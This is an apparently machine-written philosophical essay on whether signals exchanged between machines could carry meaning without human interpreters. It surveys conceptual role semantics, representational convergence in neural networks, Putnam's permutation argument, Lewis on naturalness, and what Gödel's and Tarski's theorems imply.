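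Without an ideal interpreter, "k7" means nothing among machines that have neither experience nor needs, because there is nobody to give it meaning. If the machines are conscious, it could mean something from the start without human involvement. The programs that stop running when they lose too much water, and that nobody built for a purpose, also have something at stake in a thin sense, though an enactivist may insist that only living things count.

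These arguments need further premises to establish that meaning depends on humans. One would have to show that machines can't be conscious or have the right kind of needs, and that no other suitable creature could use their signals. The claim that humans must also maintain this meaning requires showing that borrowed meaning lasts only while someone conscious keeps interpreting it. Bennett raises almost the opposite worry, that a machine with feelings unlike ours might mean what it says and still be incomprehensible to us.

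## Meaning from relations among symbols

According to *conceptual role semantics*, a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols, not from outside sources such as intentions, chains of use, selection or feelings. This account is the most favourable to the idea that machines can fix meaning among themselves, because their symbols can stand in such relations whether or not any people exist.

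*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) borrows the example of *f = ma* from Ned Block. The equation states how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another, though it doesn't quite define them. Most people who learn it can say very little about what force or mass ultimately is, yet their thoughts about the equation aren't meaningless. The idea is clearest in logic. A symbol in a computer means "and" if joining two sentences with it makes a true sentence when both are true and a false one otherwise. What the symbol looks like and who chose it make no difference.

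Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom developed a version for whole languages, *inferentialism*, on which a sentence's meaning consists in what it follows from and what follows from it. For example, "the valve is shut" means what it does partly because it implies that the valve isn't open and that no water is passing through it. On this view, a parrot that squawks "red" at every red thing doesn't mean red, because it infers nothing from its squawk, not even that the thing has a colour. Brandom adds that inference is a social practice. Someone who asserts that the valve is shut takes on a commitment, and others can ask her for reasons and hold her to the consequences.

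Sellars thought that words relate to what people see and do, as well as to other words. His account includes the step from seeing a shut valve to saying that it is shut, and the step from deciding to open it to opening it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise argues that even an inferential theory has to connect language with perception and action. The claim that relations among words could be enough is therefore more radical than either view.

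### Meaning without reference

Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus that listened in on the cable lacked meaning because it had no contact with coconuts or bears. Piantadosi and Hill object that this conclusion assumes reference determines meaning. "Justice" and "wit" have no obvious referents. People can think about an aphid-sized accordion, though none exists, and can work out that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the two names without knowing that.

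Even for an ordinary word like "stamp", people can't be learning a list of referents. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very big parcels, and intelligent ants might use a chemical scent. Nobody considered all these possibilities when learning the word. Roughly, a stamp is something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it, so when credit cards were introduced, it was immediately clear that people could buy stamps with them.

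If a language model has learned that people put stamps on letters to have them delivered, it has acquired part of this role. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach such roles because human thinking produced it, so a model can work back from the text to the thinking, much as astronomers can work back from the moon's movements to a theory of gravity. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single changing quantity. Some direct evidence comes from a model that learned only from text and recovered important parts of the way people arrange colours by similarity.

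It follows that knowing a model was trained to predict tokens is not enough to tell whether it has meaning. One has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This undercuts the part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that relied on the training task. Specialists were split even before chatbots became common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

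The examples about stamps and justice show that meaning is more than reference, but not that a system could mean anything if none of its words referred. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that it could, and treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some concepts but not for others. They are less convincing when they suggest that the right relations let someone determine what a word refers to. Before anyone knew chemistry, "water" had the same relations to "rain", "thirst" and "river" on Earth as on Putnam's Twin Earth, but the word referred to a different liquid on each.

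### How far definitions can go

Harnad's Chinese dictionary seemed to show that a learner can't work out what words mean from other words alone. A small example shows how much help the learner needs. Suppose someone knows all the words in these definitions except the six in the left-hand column.

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| water | something wet |
| wet | covered in water |
| pipe | something with a valve that carries water |
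| valve | something that shuts a pipe |
| leak | water coming out of a pipe |
| flood | water from a big leak |

Looking up "flood" leads to "leak", then to "pipe", then to "valve", and then back to "pipe". But if somebody shows a learner what "wet" and "valve" mean, she can work out "water", then "pipe", then "leak" and "flood". Not every pair of words would be enough, because a learner who knew only "pipe" and "valve" would still be led from "water" to "wet" and back again.

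Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, did the same for four English dictionaries. They drew an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. Then they removed the words that no definition uses, such as "flood" here, and repeated this until they could remove no more. About a tenth of each dictionary was left. In what remained, they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would break every circle of definitions. This set had 373 words for the Cambridge dictionary, 452 for Longman, 1,094 for WordNet and 1,396 for Merriam-Webster, between 1 and 2 per cent of the words they analysed in each case.

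These figures are rough because Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the most common meaning of each word and ignored grammar. The two larger numbers are also only close to the minimum, because the exact minimum is so hard to find.

The study counts how many words a learner can't get from definitions, and shows how much a learner can get from definitions once it has those few words. It doesn't test the belief of Harnad, one of its co-authors, that a learner has to acquire such a set by dealing with things directly. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad allows that a robot that had learned its first words by handling things could learn the rest from a language model.

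A defender of conceptual roles can reply that circularity makes meanings hard to learn but doesn't prevent symbols from having them. The terms in *f = ma* are also defined through one another. A learner needs somewhere to start, but a system that already has all the relations doesn't.

### Can two systems mean the same?

But no two systems have the same relations. One maintenance program may have learned that leaks follow hard frosts, while another, in a warmer town, hasn't. If every link contributes to meaning, "leak" means something different in each program. The two programs then can't really disagree about whether there is a leak, and the word's meaning in each program changes whenever that program learns something new about leaks. Fodor and Lepore made this objection, and it remains the standard one to such theories.

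One response is that only some links count toward meaning, such as the link between "leak" and "escape" but not the link between "leak" and "frost". Quine doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of link in a principled way. Another response, which Joo Yull Rhee gives in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is that communication requires only similar meanings. In a physics lesson, one student pictures a diagram, another follows the algebra and a third remembers an experiment. They can still discuss the same quantities because their ways of thinking about them overlap and they can correct one another.

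This is surely how people manage in practice, but it doesn't yet answer Fodor and Lepore. Saying that two webs of relations overlap requires knowing which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. If a point can be identified only by its links, matching the points is as hard as deciding whether two words mean the same thing. Experiments on neural networks have made the problem look easier to solve, because they compare whole webs without first matching words by meaning.

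### Similar maps in separate networks

One can think of a network's vectors as points on a map with very many dimensions. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*: as networks become more capable, their maps converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network has learned from text and another from images. They used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia, giving the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. For each item they found its *k* nearest neighbours on the two maps, where *k* was 10. If *A* is the set of neighbours on one map and *B* the set on the other, the agreement for that item is

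|*A* ∩ *B*| / *k*,

which is 1 if the neighbours are all the same and about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision networks.

Other work does without the captions. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one model's map to another's without any examples of which vectors belonged together. One constraint in such methods is that translating a vector there and back should return the original. Earlier researchers had used similar methods to extract bilingual dictionaries from the maps of two languages. So a point's position relative to the others in its map can sometimes be enough to find its counterpart in another map, which would be surprising if Fodor and Lepore's objection were right.

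However, some of the reported similarity comes from the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with longer vectors can look alike even when their contents are unrelated. Networks with more layers also give researchers more chances to find a pair of layers that match by chance. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of how well two whole maps match, but stayed near 0.85 for agreement about neighbours. As the language models became more capable, the networks agreed more about which items were close together, but not about how close those items were.

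*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast is hard to interpret because the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) make a more damaging criticism of the agreement about neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour may not be very near. Given millions of pictures, a vision network might match a car with other cars seen from the same angle, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car. In their tests, the score fell from 0.135 with the original pictures, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, to 0.008 with 15 million items.

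Pairs of language models and pairs of vision networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collection, so its size alone did not make agreement impossible. Agreement between text and images also held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement between text and images only up to about 100 to 250 words.

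### The world, the data or the method?

The method of comparison can't explain all the agreement, because some of it remains after the shuffling and is well above chance. But human data could explain much of it. Language models learn from largely the same internet, so it isn't surprising that their maps are similar enough to translate between. Vision networks learn from different data, but people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect broad agreement from overlapping internet data.

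The world could still be the source. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble lorries, both in photographs and in what people write, and people's categories probably follow such resemblances. The machines may learn the world's structure through human data. Separating the two explanations would require networks whose data no human had selected or described, such as two groups of machines that each learned to manage their own pipes using only sensors. If their maps matched, human data could not be the reason, though similar tasks or similar designs still might be.

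Even a match that came from the world wouldn't by itself show what the points on the maps were about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns that the networks may rely on the same spurious correlations. If cows usually stand on grass, two networks could agree perfectly about cow pictures because both had learned to detect grass.

### From matching maps to reference

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) argues that the matching maps are evidence of reference. Researchers have used language models' maps to extract bilingual dictionaries without paired examples, which Søgaard argues would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among words. Søgaard claims only that the models have *weak* reference, which relates words to some representation of the world, such as images or recordings of brain activity, and not *strong* reference, which relates words to the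 world itself.

The argument's first step is doubtful because English and German speakers draw much the same inferences from corresponding words, so two webs that contained only inferential relations might match as well. Matches with images are better evidence because images aren't made of words. But they still connect one representation with another, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask what connects the images' vectors to things. Søgaard answers that models use the structure their maps share with the world, and tend to do better when the match is closer. That makes the match more than a coincidence, but his answer then relies on success and function as well as relations among symbols.

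Søgaard has a stronger argument that internal relations matter alongside history. Suppose two networks learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door", the only one in their data about slamming doors. One learns to predict "door" from "slams", and the other learns to predict it from "Benny". Both have the same historical connection to human speech, but the first seems to have a better grasp of the sentence. Søgaard concludes that both relations and history can fix reference. Colour words may depend more on their relations to other words, and proper names on a historical chain of use. That seems right, and it explains why "water" on Twin Earth is a problem for a purely relational theory while "and" isn't.

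Rhee gives history a larger role. "Paris" occurs near "France" and "Louvre" because people have visited, mapped and argued about the city. Training turns these traces of human practice into numerical relations that the model can use. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified the pattern, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. The experiment shows that the pattern helps to produce the text, but it might do that equally well if it tracked how people talk about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. Rhee claims only that models trained on people's words may have a derivative kind of reference. This leaves open whether relations among symbols could support reference among machines that never learned words from people.

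Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé deny that models have grounding of any kind. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, they compare two routes from a question to a set of propositions, treating each proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In a situation *h*, let *P*(*h*) be the propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. Let *M*(*h*) be the propositions that a user finds in the model's answer. The answer is sound if

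*M*(*h*) ⊆ *P*(*h*),

so that it contains nothing the person couldn't have concluded. When an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, for instance, its answer failed this test. Only people have a further arrow in the diagram, which runs from their situation directly to the world and stands for experience. The three conclude that language models *circumvent* the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded.

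The diagram can't establish this conclusion because it makes a human user responsible for interpreting every output from the start. It also counts a camera's images and a robot's sensor readings as more content rather than as contact with the world, but one could say the same of signals from the eye. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé reply that people have experience while machines only process representations, so their argument depends on the view that meaning requires experience.

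They also answer Piantadosi and Hill, arguing that human concepts get their roles from perception and social practice, and that a model learns only shadows of those roles. This explains where the relations came from, but someone who thinks meaning consists in the relations will say that their origin doesn't matter, which is hard to deny for the word "and".

### Relations without people

The relations among the machines' words do not change when the last human dies. "Leak" is still connected with "water", "pipe" and "valve", so on this account the messages keep their meaning even if nobody goes on reading them. The connections may change over the centuries as machines learn from one another's messages. If similar connections are enough for sameness of meaning, the word's meaning would change gradually, as the meanings of human words do.

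The signal "k7" is harder to judge because the machines that invented it have only a few dozen signals. Søgaard requires a web of relations to cover a sizeable range of everyday concepts, partly so that a water clock doesn't count as understanding time, and the machines might not meet that standard. But if a signal's role includes its links to perception and action, as Sellars thought, "k7" has a fairly definite role. It follows from certain readings, leads to a valve closing, and is incompatible with whatever signal means that all is well. No human gave it this role, so the origin claim is false on this version of the account.

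Brandom would also want the machines to hold one another to their claims. The machines could do something like this by demanding a second reading from any program that had recently sent a false "k7". Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that language models trained on feedback aren't really accountable, because commitments require a conscious agent who understands reasons. They would say the same of these machines, but their objection doesn't require the agent to be human.

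To translate "k7", an engineer would probably have to watch the pipes and see when the machines send the signal and what they do next. Matching the machines' map with the map of a human language would probably not be enough, because a few dozen signals would give her very little to match. The results for text and images also suggest that machines with unfamiliar senses might share only broad categories with us.

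Another reason to look at the pipes is that programs managing an electricity supply might invent signals with exactly the same relations among them, including one that opens a circuit breaker where "k7" closes a valve. If only these relations counted, the two signals would have the same meaning, even though one system's sensors are in water and the other's are on a power line.

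## Why agreement among sentences leaves reference open

A result in logic is more general than the case of the water and electricity supplies. It shows that one can change what every word in a language refers to, all at once, without changing which sentences are true. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Putnam used this result to argue that the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to, however many true sentences we have.

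### Rearranging three things

Suppose a building contains only a tank, a pump and a boiler. Only the tank leaks. It feeds the pump, which feeds the boiler. The programs that manage the building have a name for each thing and two predicates, "leaks" and "feeds".

In logic, a *structure* is a set of objects with an assignment of the vocabulary to them. The middle column of the table gives the ordinary assignment. The right column gives another, made by replacing the tank with the pump, the pump with the boiler, and the boiler with the tank throughout the middle column.

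| Word | Ordinary assignment | Rearranged assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Tank" | the tank | the pump |
| "Pump" | the pump | the boiler |
| "Boiler" | the boiler | the tank |
| "leaks" | the tank | the pump |
| "feeds" | tank to pump, pump to boiler | pump to boiler, boiler to tank |

On the ordinary assignment, "Tank leaks" is true because "Tank" refers to the tank and "leaks" applies to it. On the rearranged assignment, the sentence is true because "Tank" refers to the pump and "leaks" applies to the pump. "Pump feeds Boiler" is still true, but it is now about the boiler and the tank. "Boiler leaks" is still false, but it is now about the tank instead of the boiler.

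The same holds for every sentence the programs can build. We can call the matching π, so π(tank) is the pump. A name that referred to *a* now refers to π(*a*), and a predicate now applies to exactly the matches of the things it applied to before. So each simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. "Something leaks" and "Everything leaks" keep theirs too, because π pairs the things one to one with none left over.

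Repairing the tank makes "Tank leaks" false under the new interpretation too, even though "Tank" now refers to the pump and nobody has touched the pump. This is because the new meaning of "leaks" applies to the pump whenever the tank is leaking, to the boiler whenever the pump is, and to the tank whenever the boiler is. "Tank leaks" is therefore true in exactly the circumstances in which it was true before.

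PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* gives the example of someone whose word "cat" applies to cherries. Putnam was arguing against a kind of realism on which even the best possible theory of the world could be false. He did not believe that anyone's "cat" applies to cherries, but he thought that realists of this kind could not rule out such interpretations.

Adding more programs doesn't help fix reference. Three things can be rearranged in six ways, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and ten things in more than three million. If the accepted sentences are true on one interpretation, they are true on all its rearrangements. Accepting another sentence may rule out an interpretation, but it then rules out the rearrangements too. A rearrangement that works for one program also works for a thousand that accept the same sentences. The programs could also accept "By 'Tank',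 program 7 refers to Tank", but the interpretation of "refers" can be rearranged too. The philosopher Jody Azzouni likewise holds that sentences with fixed truth values can do little by themselves to fix reference.

### Infinite sizes and Newman's objection

A rearrangement leaves the number of things unchanged. The *Löwenheim-Skolem theorem* shows that when there are infinitely many things, sentences may fail to fix even their number. It concerns first-order sentences, in which "all" and "some" range over things and never over properties or sets of those things:

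*If a set of first-order sentences with a countable vocabulary is true in some structure with infinitely many objects, then for every infinite size it is true in some structure of that size.*

A vocabulary is countable if you can number its words 1, 2, 3 and so on, as you can with any human language. Infinite collections can differ in size. Georg Cantor proved that a line has too many points to pair them off with the whole numbers. By the theorem, all the first-order truths about the points on a line also hold in a structure with only as many objects as there are whole numbers. The first-order truths about whole numbers also hold in larger structures, which must contain extra "numbers" beyond all the ordinary ones.

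Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thought this theorem added very little to Putnam's argument, though Putnam gave it a prominent place. If a theory is consistent, it is true in some structure, and we can copy the pattern of that structure onto any other objects as long as there are enough of them. The theorem shows only that any infinite number is enough. Lewis remarks that it would already be incredible if the only thing a consistent theory could get wrong were how many things there are.

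The mathematician Max Newman had made much the same point in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning that physical things stand in *some* relations whose pattern matches the one we perceive. Newman objected that this is hardly any knowledge. We can define a relation that holds from a spoon to the Moon and from the Moon to Cleopatra, and it has the same pattern as "feeds" in the building. Any three things stand in a relation like that, so claiming that some three things do amounts to claiming that at least three things exist.

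This is less of a problem for the matching maps that researchers have found in separate neural networks, because they compare two particular relations, closeness in one network and closeness in the other, which could easily have failed to match. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a method that lines up the map of a vision network with that of a language model without any paired examples. The method put 51 per cent of pictures into the right one of ten categories, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

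But two maps can match without being maps of anything real. Ramidi and Scharp give the example of dragons, which don't exist. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, the corresponding words are close together in Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents. Like Rhee, they attribute the maps' connection with the world to the human experience that shaped the texts and pictures.

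Williams also holds that a shared structure isn't enough, because shared structures are too easy to find, and that the system has to use the structure. A rat has brain cells that are each most active in one place, and the cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. On several models of how rats plan a route, the rat's brain runs through these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The connections would also match the layout of some shopping centre the rat has never visited, but that match doesn't help explain how the rat finds its food.

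### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Watching people use their words may not be enough to rule out even rearrangements as wild as Putnam's. Quine's rabbit example shows why. A linguist is trying to learn an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The word could mean *rabbit*, *undetached rabbit part* or *brief stage in the life of a rabbit*, and the linguist can't tell which by pointing.

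The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask this, she needs the speaker's words for "is the same as", and someone who thinks "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts can translate those words as "belongs with". Each translation of "gavagai" fits the speaker's answers, provided the linguist adjusts her translations of other words to match.

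In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) argues that relations among words are still evidence of what they refer to. Suppose a linguist suspects that "gavagai" means either *rabbit* or *cooked meal*, and that "snark" means *fur*. If speakers expect snark whenever there is gavagai, "gavagai" probably means *rabbit*. If they never do, it probably means *cooked meal*. The reasoning is good, but the linguist had to start with a shortlist of meanings for "gavagai" and a guess about "snark".

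In a more useful example, he imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. A short text in both Linear A and English could be enough to decipher the whole book. One could also find a way to read a random string of the same signs as a set of truths about the world, but the key would be enormous because it would have to contain all the information the string lacked.

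Most rearrangements need long keys as well, because in a building with thousands of things, one would usually have to list what each was matched with. Rejecting interpretations that take too long to state would therefore rule out most rearrangements, but some strange ones are short. Quine suggested one that takes only a sentence to describe: a word that seems to refer to a rabbit refers instead to the whole universe apart from that rabbit, with the predicates adjusted to match.

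### "Just more theory"

However, the programs in the building do more than accept sentences. One of them sends "Tank leaks" when a sensor on the tank triggers it, but not when the pump leaks. It is natural to say that "Tank" refers to the tank because of this causal connection, as Kripke might say that a name refers to whatever lies at the start of its chain of use.

Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just more theory". Suppose the programs also accept "Tank causes uses of the word 'Tank'". On the ordinary assignment, "causes" relates the tank to those uses. If we rearrange what "causes" refers to along with everything else, it relates the pump to them, so the sentence is still true and "Tank" still refers to the pump. Adding a sentence to explain what "causes" refers to wouldn't help, because Putnam could rearrange what its words refer to as well. As *Einleitung* (2025),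 an introduction to a German edition of his essays, puts it, a theory of reference would have several interpretations of its own, and so on without end.

Lewis replied that Putnam had mistaken what the causal theory requires. It requires that each word stand in the causal relation itself to the thing it refers to, not that an interpretation make a sentence about causation true. The pump doesn't cause the programs to use the word "Tank", and reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change that, so the rearranged interpretation fails.

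Putnam can still ask what Lewis's words "causal relation" refer to. Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, grants that nobody can win such an argument, because every answer uses words and the challenger can ask what those refer to. But an answer can be true even if it doesn't end the questioning. This seems right, since the challenge would work equally well against a correct account of reference.

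Lewis concluded that what fixes reference can't be entirely up to us. He thought Putnam's reply was tempting because people tend to think, mistakenly, that we make a theory of reference true by deciding to use words that way. Putnam wrote that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If that were so, a causal connection could matter only because we had decided it should, and that decision would be one more thing we say or think, open to reinterpretation like the rest.

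The objection that a sensor reading is only one more symbol arises here too. Putnam later turned his argument against a similar view of human perception, that people are aware only of representations in their own minds. Reynolds responds in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference* that anyone who holds a causal theory of reference should accept that we perceive things directly. For the programs, it may be enough that escaping water causes the reading, whatever else the reading may represent.

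### Natural candidates for reference

Lewis relied on naturalness rather than causation to rule out the rearrangements. He thought that some things and classes of things are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural. His example of a poor candidate is an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe.

Nelson Goodman's word "grue" illustrates the idea. On one version, a thing is grue if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. Yet people who say that emeralds are green mean green, not grue, and Lewis would explain this partly by the fact that green things resemble one another more than grue things do.

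On his account, the right interpretation strikes the best balance between making what speakers believe true and giving their words natural referents. Physical properties such as mass are the most natural. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of physical properties would have to be, so being a cat or a puddle is fairly natural and being grue is less so. In the building example, *is leaking* is reasonably natural, and more natural than *is matched with something that is leaking*, so the rearranged assignment is a worse interpretation even though it makes all the same sentences true.

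Putnam called this talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and Lewis replied that he saw nothing wrong with sounding medieval. A better objection is that naturalness leaves some cases open. In a footnote, Lewis doubts that undetached rabbit parts are much worse candidates than rabbits. Naturalness also can't settle the choice between water and electricity, because leaks and electrical faults are about equally natural, so that choice has to be settled by causal connections.

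Neither constraint is specific to people. A sensor can connect a word with a tank no matter who installed it, and if green things really are more alike than grue things, that is true for machines too.

### What a learner can recover from text

People have reasons for writing what they write, so human text is more than a list of accepted sentences. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could recover with the help of such reasons. Bender and Koller had argued that someone who saw a lot of computer code, but never what it did, could not learn to run it. Critics pointed out that programmers often add *assertions*, lines that check whether two expressions have the same value. Programmers usually expect these assertions to hold, so the code contains clues to its own meaning.

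The proofs concern a learner in a much better position than any language model. It can choose any two expressions, *e* and *e′*, and any context *κ*, which is the text that comes before and after them. It then gets a correct answer to the question whether they have the same value there:

ℵ(*e*, *e′* | *κ*) = 1 if *e* and *e′* have the same value in *κ*, and 0 otherwise.

After a finite number of questions, the learner must assign a representation to each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then tell from the representations alone whether two expressions have the same value in any given context.

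This is possible if the language is *strongly transparent*, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums are like this, since "2+6" is always eight. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each has the same value as "2+6", and stops at the first yes. That string's position in the order becomes the representation. The search always ends, because it will reach "2+6" itself if no earlier string matches. The searches for "8" and "4+4" stop at the same string, so all three expressions get the same number.

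However, the learner has found out only that the three expressions have the same value. It cannot tell from the answers that this value is eight, because every answer would be the same if we swapped eight and nine throughout the assignment. Merrill and colleagues count this as success because they require the representations to preserve only sameness of value. Rearranging the values preserves that too, so even this powerful learner recovers nothing that would settle what the expressions refer to.

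The learner can fail even at this more modest task when values depend on context. The counterexample is a family of languages, each with its own hidden number *m*, which may be infinite. A short program in such a language checks whether some number *n* is less than *m*, and the learner has to find out whether this check is true for every *n*. Suppose it tries various values of *n* up to 100 and the check comes out true each time. These answers fit an infinite *m*, but they also fit *m* = 101, which would make the check false when *n* is 101. Whenever the learner stops testing, some finite *m* still fits all the answers.

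The learner fails because no finite number of questions can rule out every possibility, and a human limited to the same questions would fail too. If *n* could never exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions would be enough. The proof also requires the learner to make no mistakes. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder still, but they don't claim to have proved anything about it.

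*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that networks trained only on expressions from an artificial logical language learned to evaluate and compare them consistently when the language was strongly transparent, but did substantially worse when it wasn't. English is not transparent, since the reference of "she" changes from one sentence to the next.

Other clues come from what people leave out. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence *entails* the second, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that for speakers who try to be both informative and brief, *x* entails *y* if and only if

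*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$).

Here *p*(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*, and *p*(*x*$) is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. The right-hand side shows how likely a speaker is to repeat *y* immediately after saying it, when the repetition adds no information. If *y* is equally unlikely after *x*, then *y* adds nothing to *x* either. Applying the test by counting sentences would need about 10 billion sentences if they were four words long, and about 10 million times as many if they were ten words long.

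The test does pick up entailment in real language models, but higher scores indicate it, where the theory predicts lower ones. Merrill, Wu and colleagues report this in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), after trying the test on pairs of sentences that people had labelled. With scores read this way, it did better than chance on most of them. One likely reason for the reversal is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In several collections of text, between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five before them, while the theory predicts less than 0.01 per cent.

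So text contains information about which sentences follow from which, though it took human labels to find out which way to read it. But entailment is again a relation among sentences. If we represent each sentence by the set of possible situations in which it is true, then *x* entails *y* when *x*'s set lies inside *y*'s. If we rearrange the situations, every set that lay inside another still does.

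### The same argument about human sentences

The permutation argument applies no matter who accepts the sentences. The building's manager also believes that the tank leaks and that it feeds the pump, and we can reassign what her English words refer to just as we can for the programs' messages. If only agreement among sentences fixed reference, her word "tank" would refer to the tank no more definitely than the programs' word does. Translating "k7" into English would then connect one word of uncertain reference with another.

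Anyone who uses the permutation argument to show that meaning needs human interpreters therefore has to say what people have that rules out the rearrangements. People have causal contact with tanks, but so do programs with sensors. People may also have experiences that settle whether they are thinking of rabbits or of rabbit parts, as Horgan and Tienson believe, but then the case for human interpreters rests on consciousness, and the permutation argument adds nothing to it.

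The remaining candidate is interpretation itself. People can decide that "Tank" refers to the tank, but their decision can connect the word to the tank only if it is already about the tank. If only further interpretation could make the decision about the tank, the same rearrangements would be possible for that interpretation too. The argument therefore counts most strongly against the view that human interpretation alone fixes reference.

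The day after the last human dies, the programs will still accept the same sentences, and the same rearrangements will still make those sentences true. If the sensor on the tank ruled out those rearrangements while people were alive, it will keep ruling them out for as long as it works.

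## What Gödel's and Tarski's theorems show about meaning

The permutation argument is about what the words of a language refer to. Two older theorems, by Kurt Gödel and Alfred Tarski, are about what a formal language can prove or express about its own sentences. Some writers have used them to argue that the meaning of a machine's symbols has to come from outside the machine.

Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. It concerns formal theories, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. In the slightly stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936, it runs:

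*If a theory is consistent, contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer program could list, then there is a sentence of arithmetic that the theory neither proves nor refutes.*

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The condition about listing the axioms matters because a theory could take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom. Such a theory would leave no sentence of arithmetic undecided, but no program could list its axioms.

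The proof gives every formula a code number, so that sentences about numbers can also be about sentences. Let *s*(*n*) be the code of the sentence that results from writing the numeral for *n* in place of *x* in the formula whose code is *n*. Now choose any property *P* that the language can express. The formula "*s*(*x*) has *P*" has a code of its own, say *k*. Writing the numeral for *k* in place of *x* gives a sentence that is true exactly when *s*(*k*) has *P*. But *s*(*k*) is the code of that same sentence. If we call the sentence ψ and its code ⌜ψ⌝, the theory can prove

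ψ ↔ *P*(⌜ψ⌝).

Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. Gödel took *P* to be the property of having no proof in the theory, which gives a sentence γ that is true exactly when the theory doesn't prove it. If the theory did prove γ, it could also prove that γ has a proof, because checking a proof is just a calculation. That would amount to refuting γ. So a consistent theory doesn't prove γ, which means that γ is true. (Rosser used a more complicated sentence to make sure that the theory can't refute it either.)

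Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic applies to the codes of its true sentences and to nothing else. If there were such a formula, its negation would express the property of not being true, and by the diagonal lemma some sentence would be true exactly when it wasn't true. The proof requires only that the language can describe its own sentences in this way, that it has ordinary negation, and that each of its sentences is either true or false. These conditions don't involve axioms or proofs. One can still define truth for the language in a richer one, which Tarski called a *metalanguage*.

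Neither theorem shows that any sentence is meaningless. A theory with one more axiom, stating that the first theory is consistent, can prove γ. Set theory can define truth for the sentences of arithmetic. γ must mean something to be true, so one can't accept Gödel's reasoning and conclude that γ is meaningless.

### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

The closest link between incompleteness and meaning is the existence of *non-standard* structures of arithmetic, which have extra "numbers" like those in the larger structures of the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem. To get one, we can start with all the true first-order sentences of arithmetic and add a new name *c*, along with the sentences "*c* > 0", "*c* > 1", "*c* > 2" and so on. Any finite number of these sentences are true of the ordinary numbers if *c* names a large enough number. By the compactness theorem, there is then a structure in which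 all the sentences are true together. It contains 0, 1, 2 and the rest, and also an object larger than all of them.

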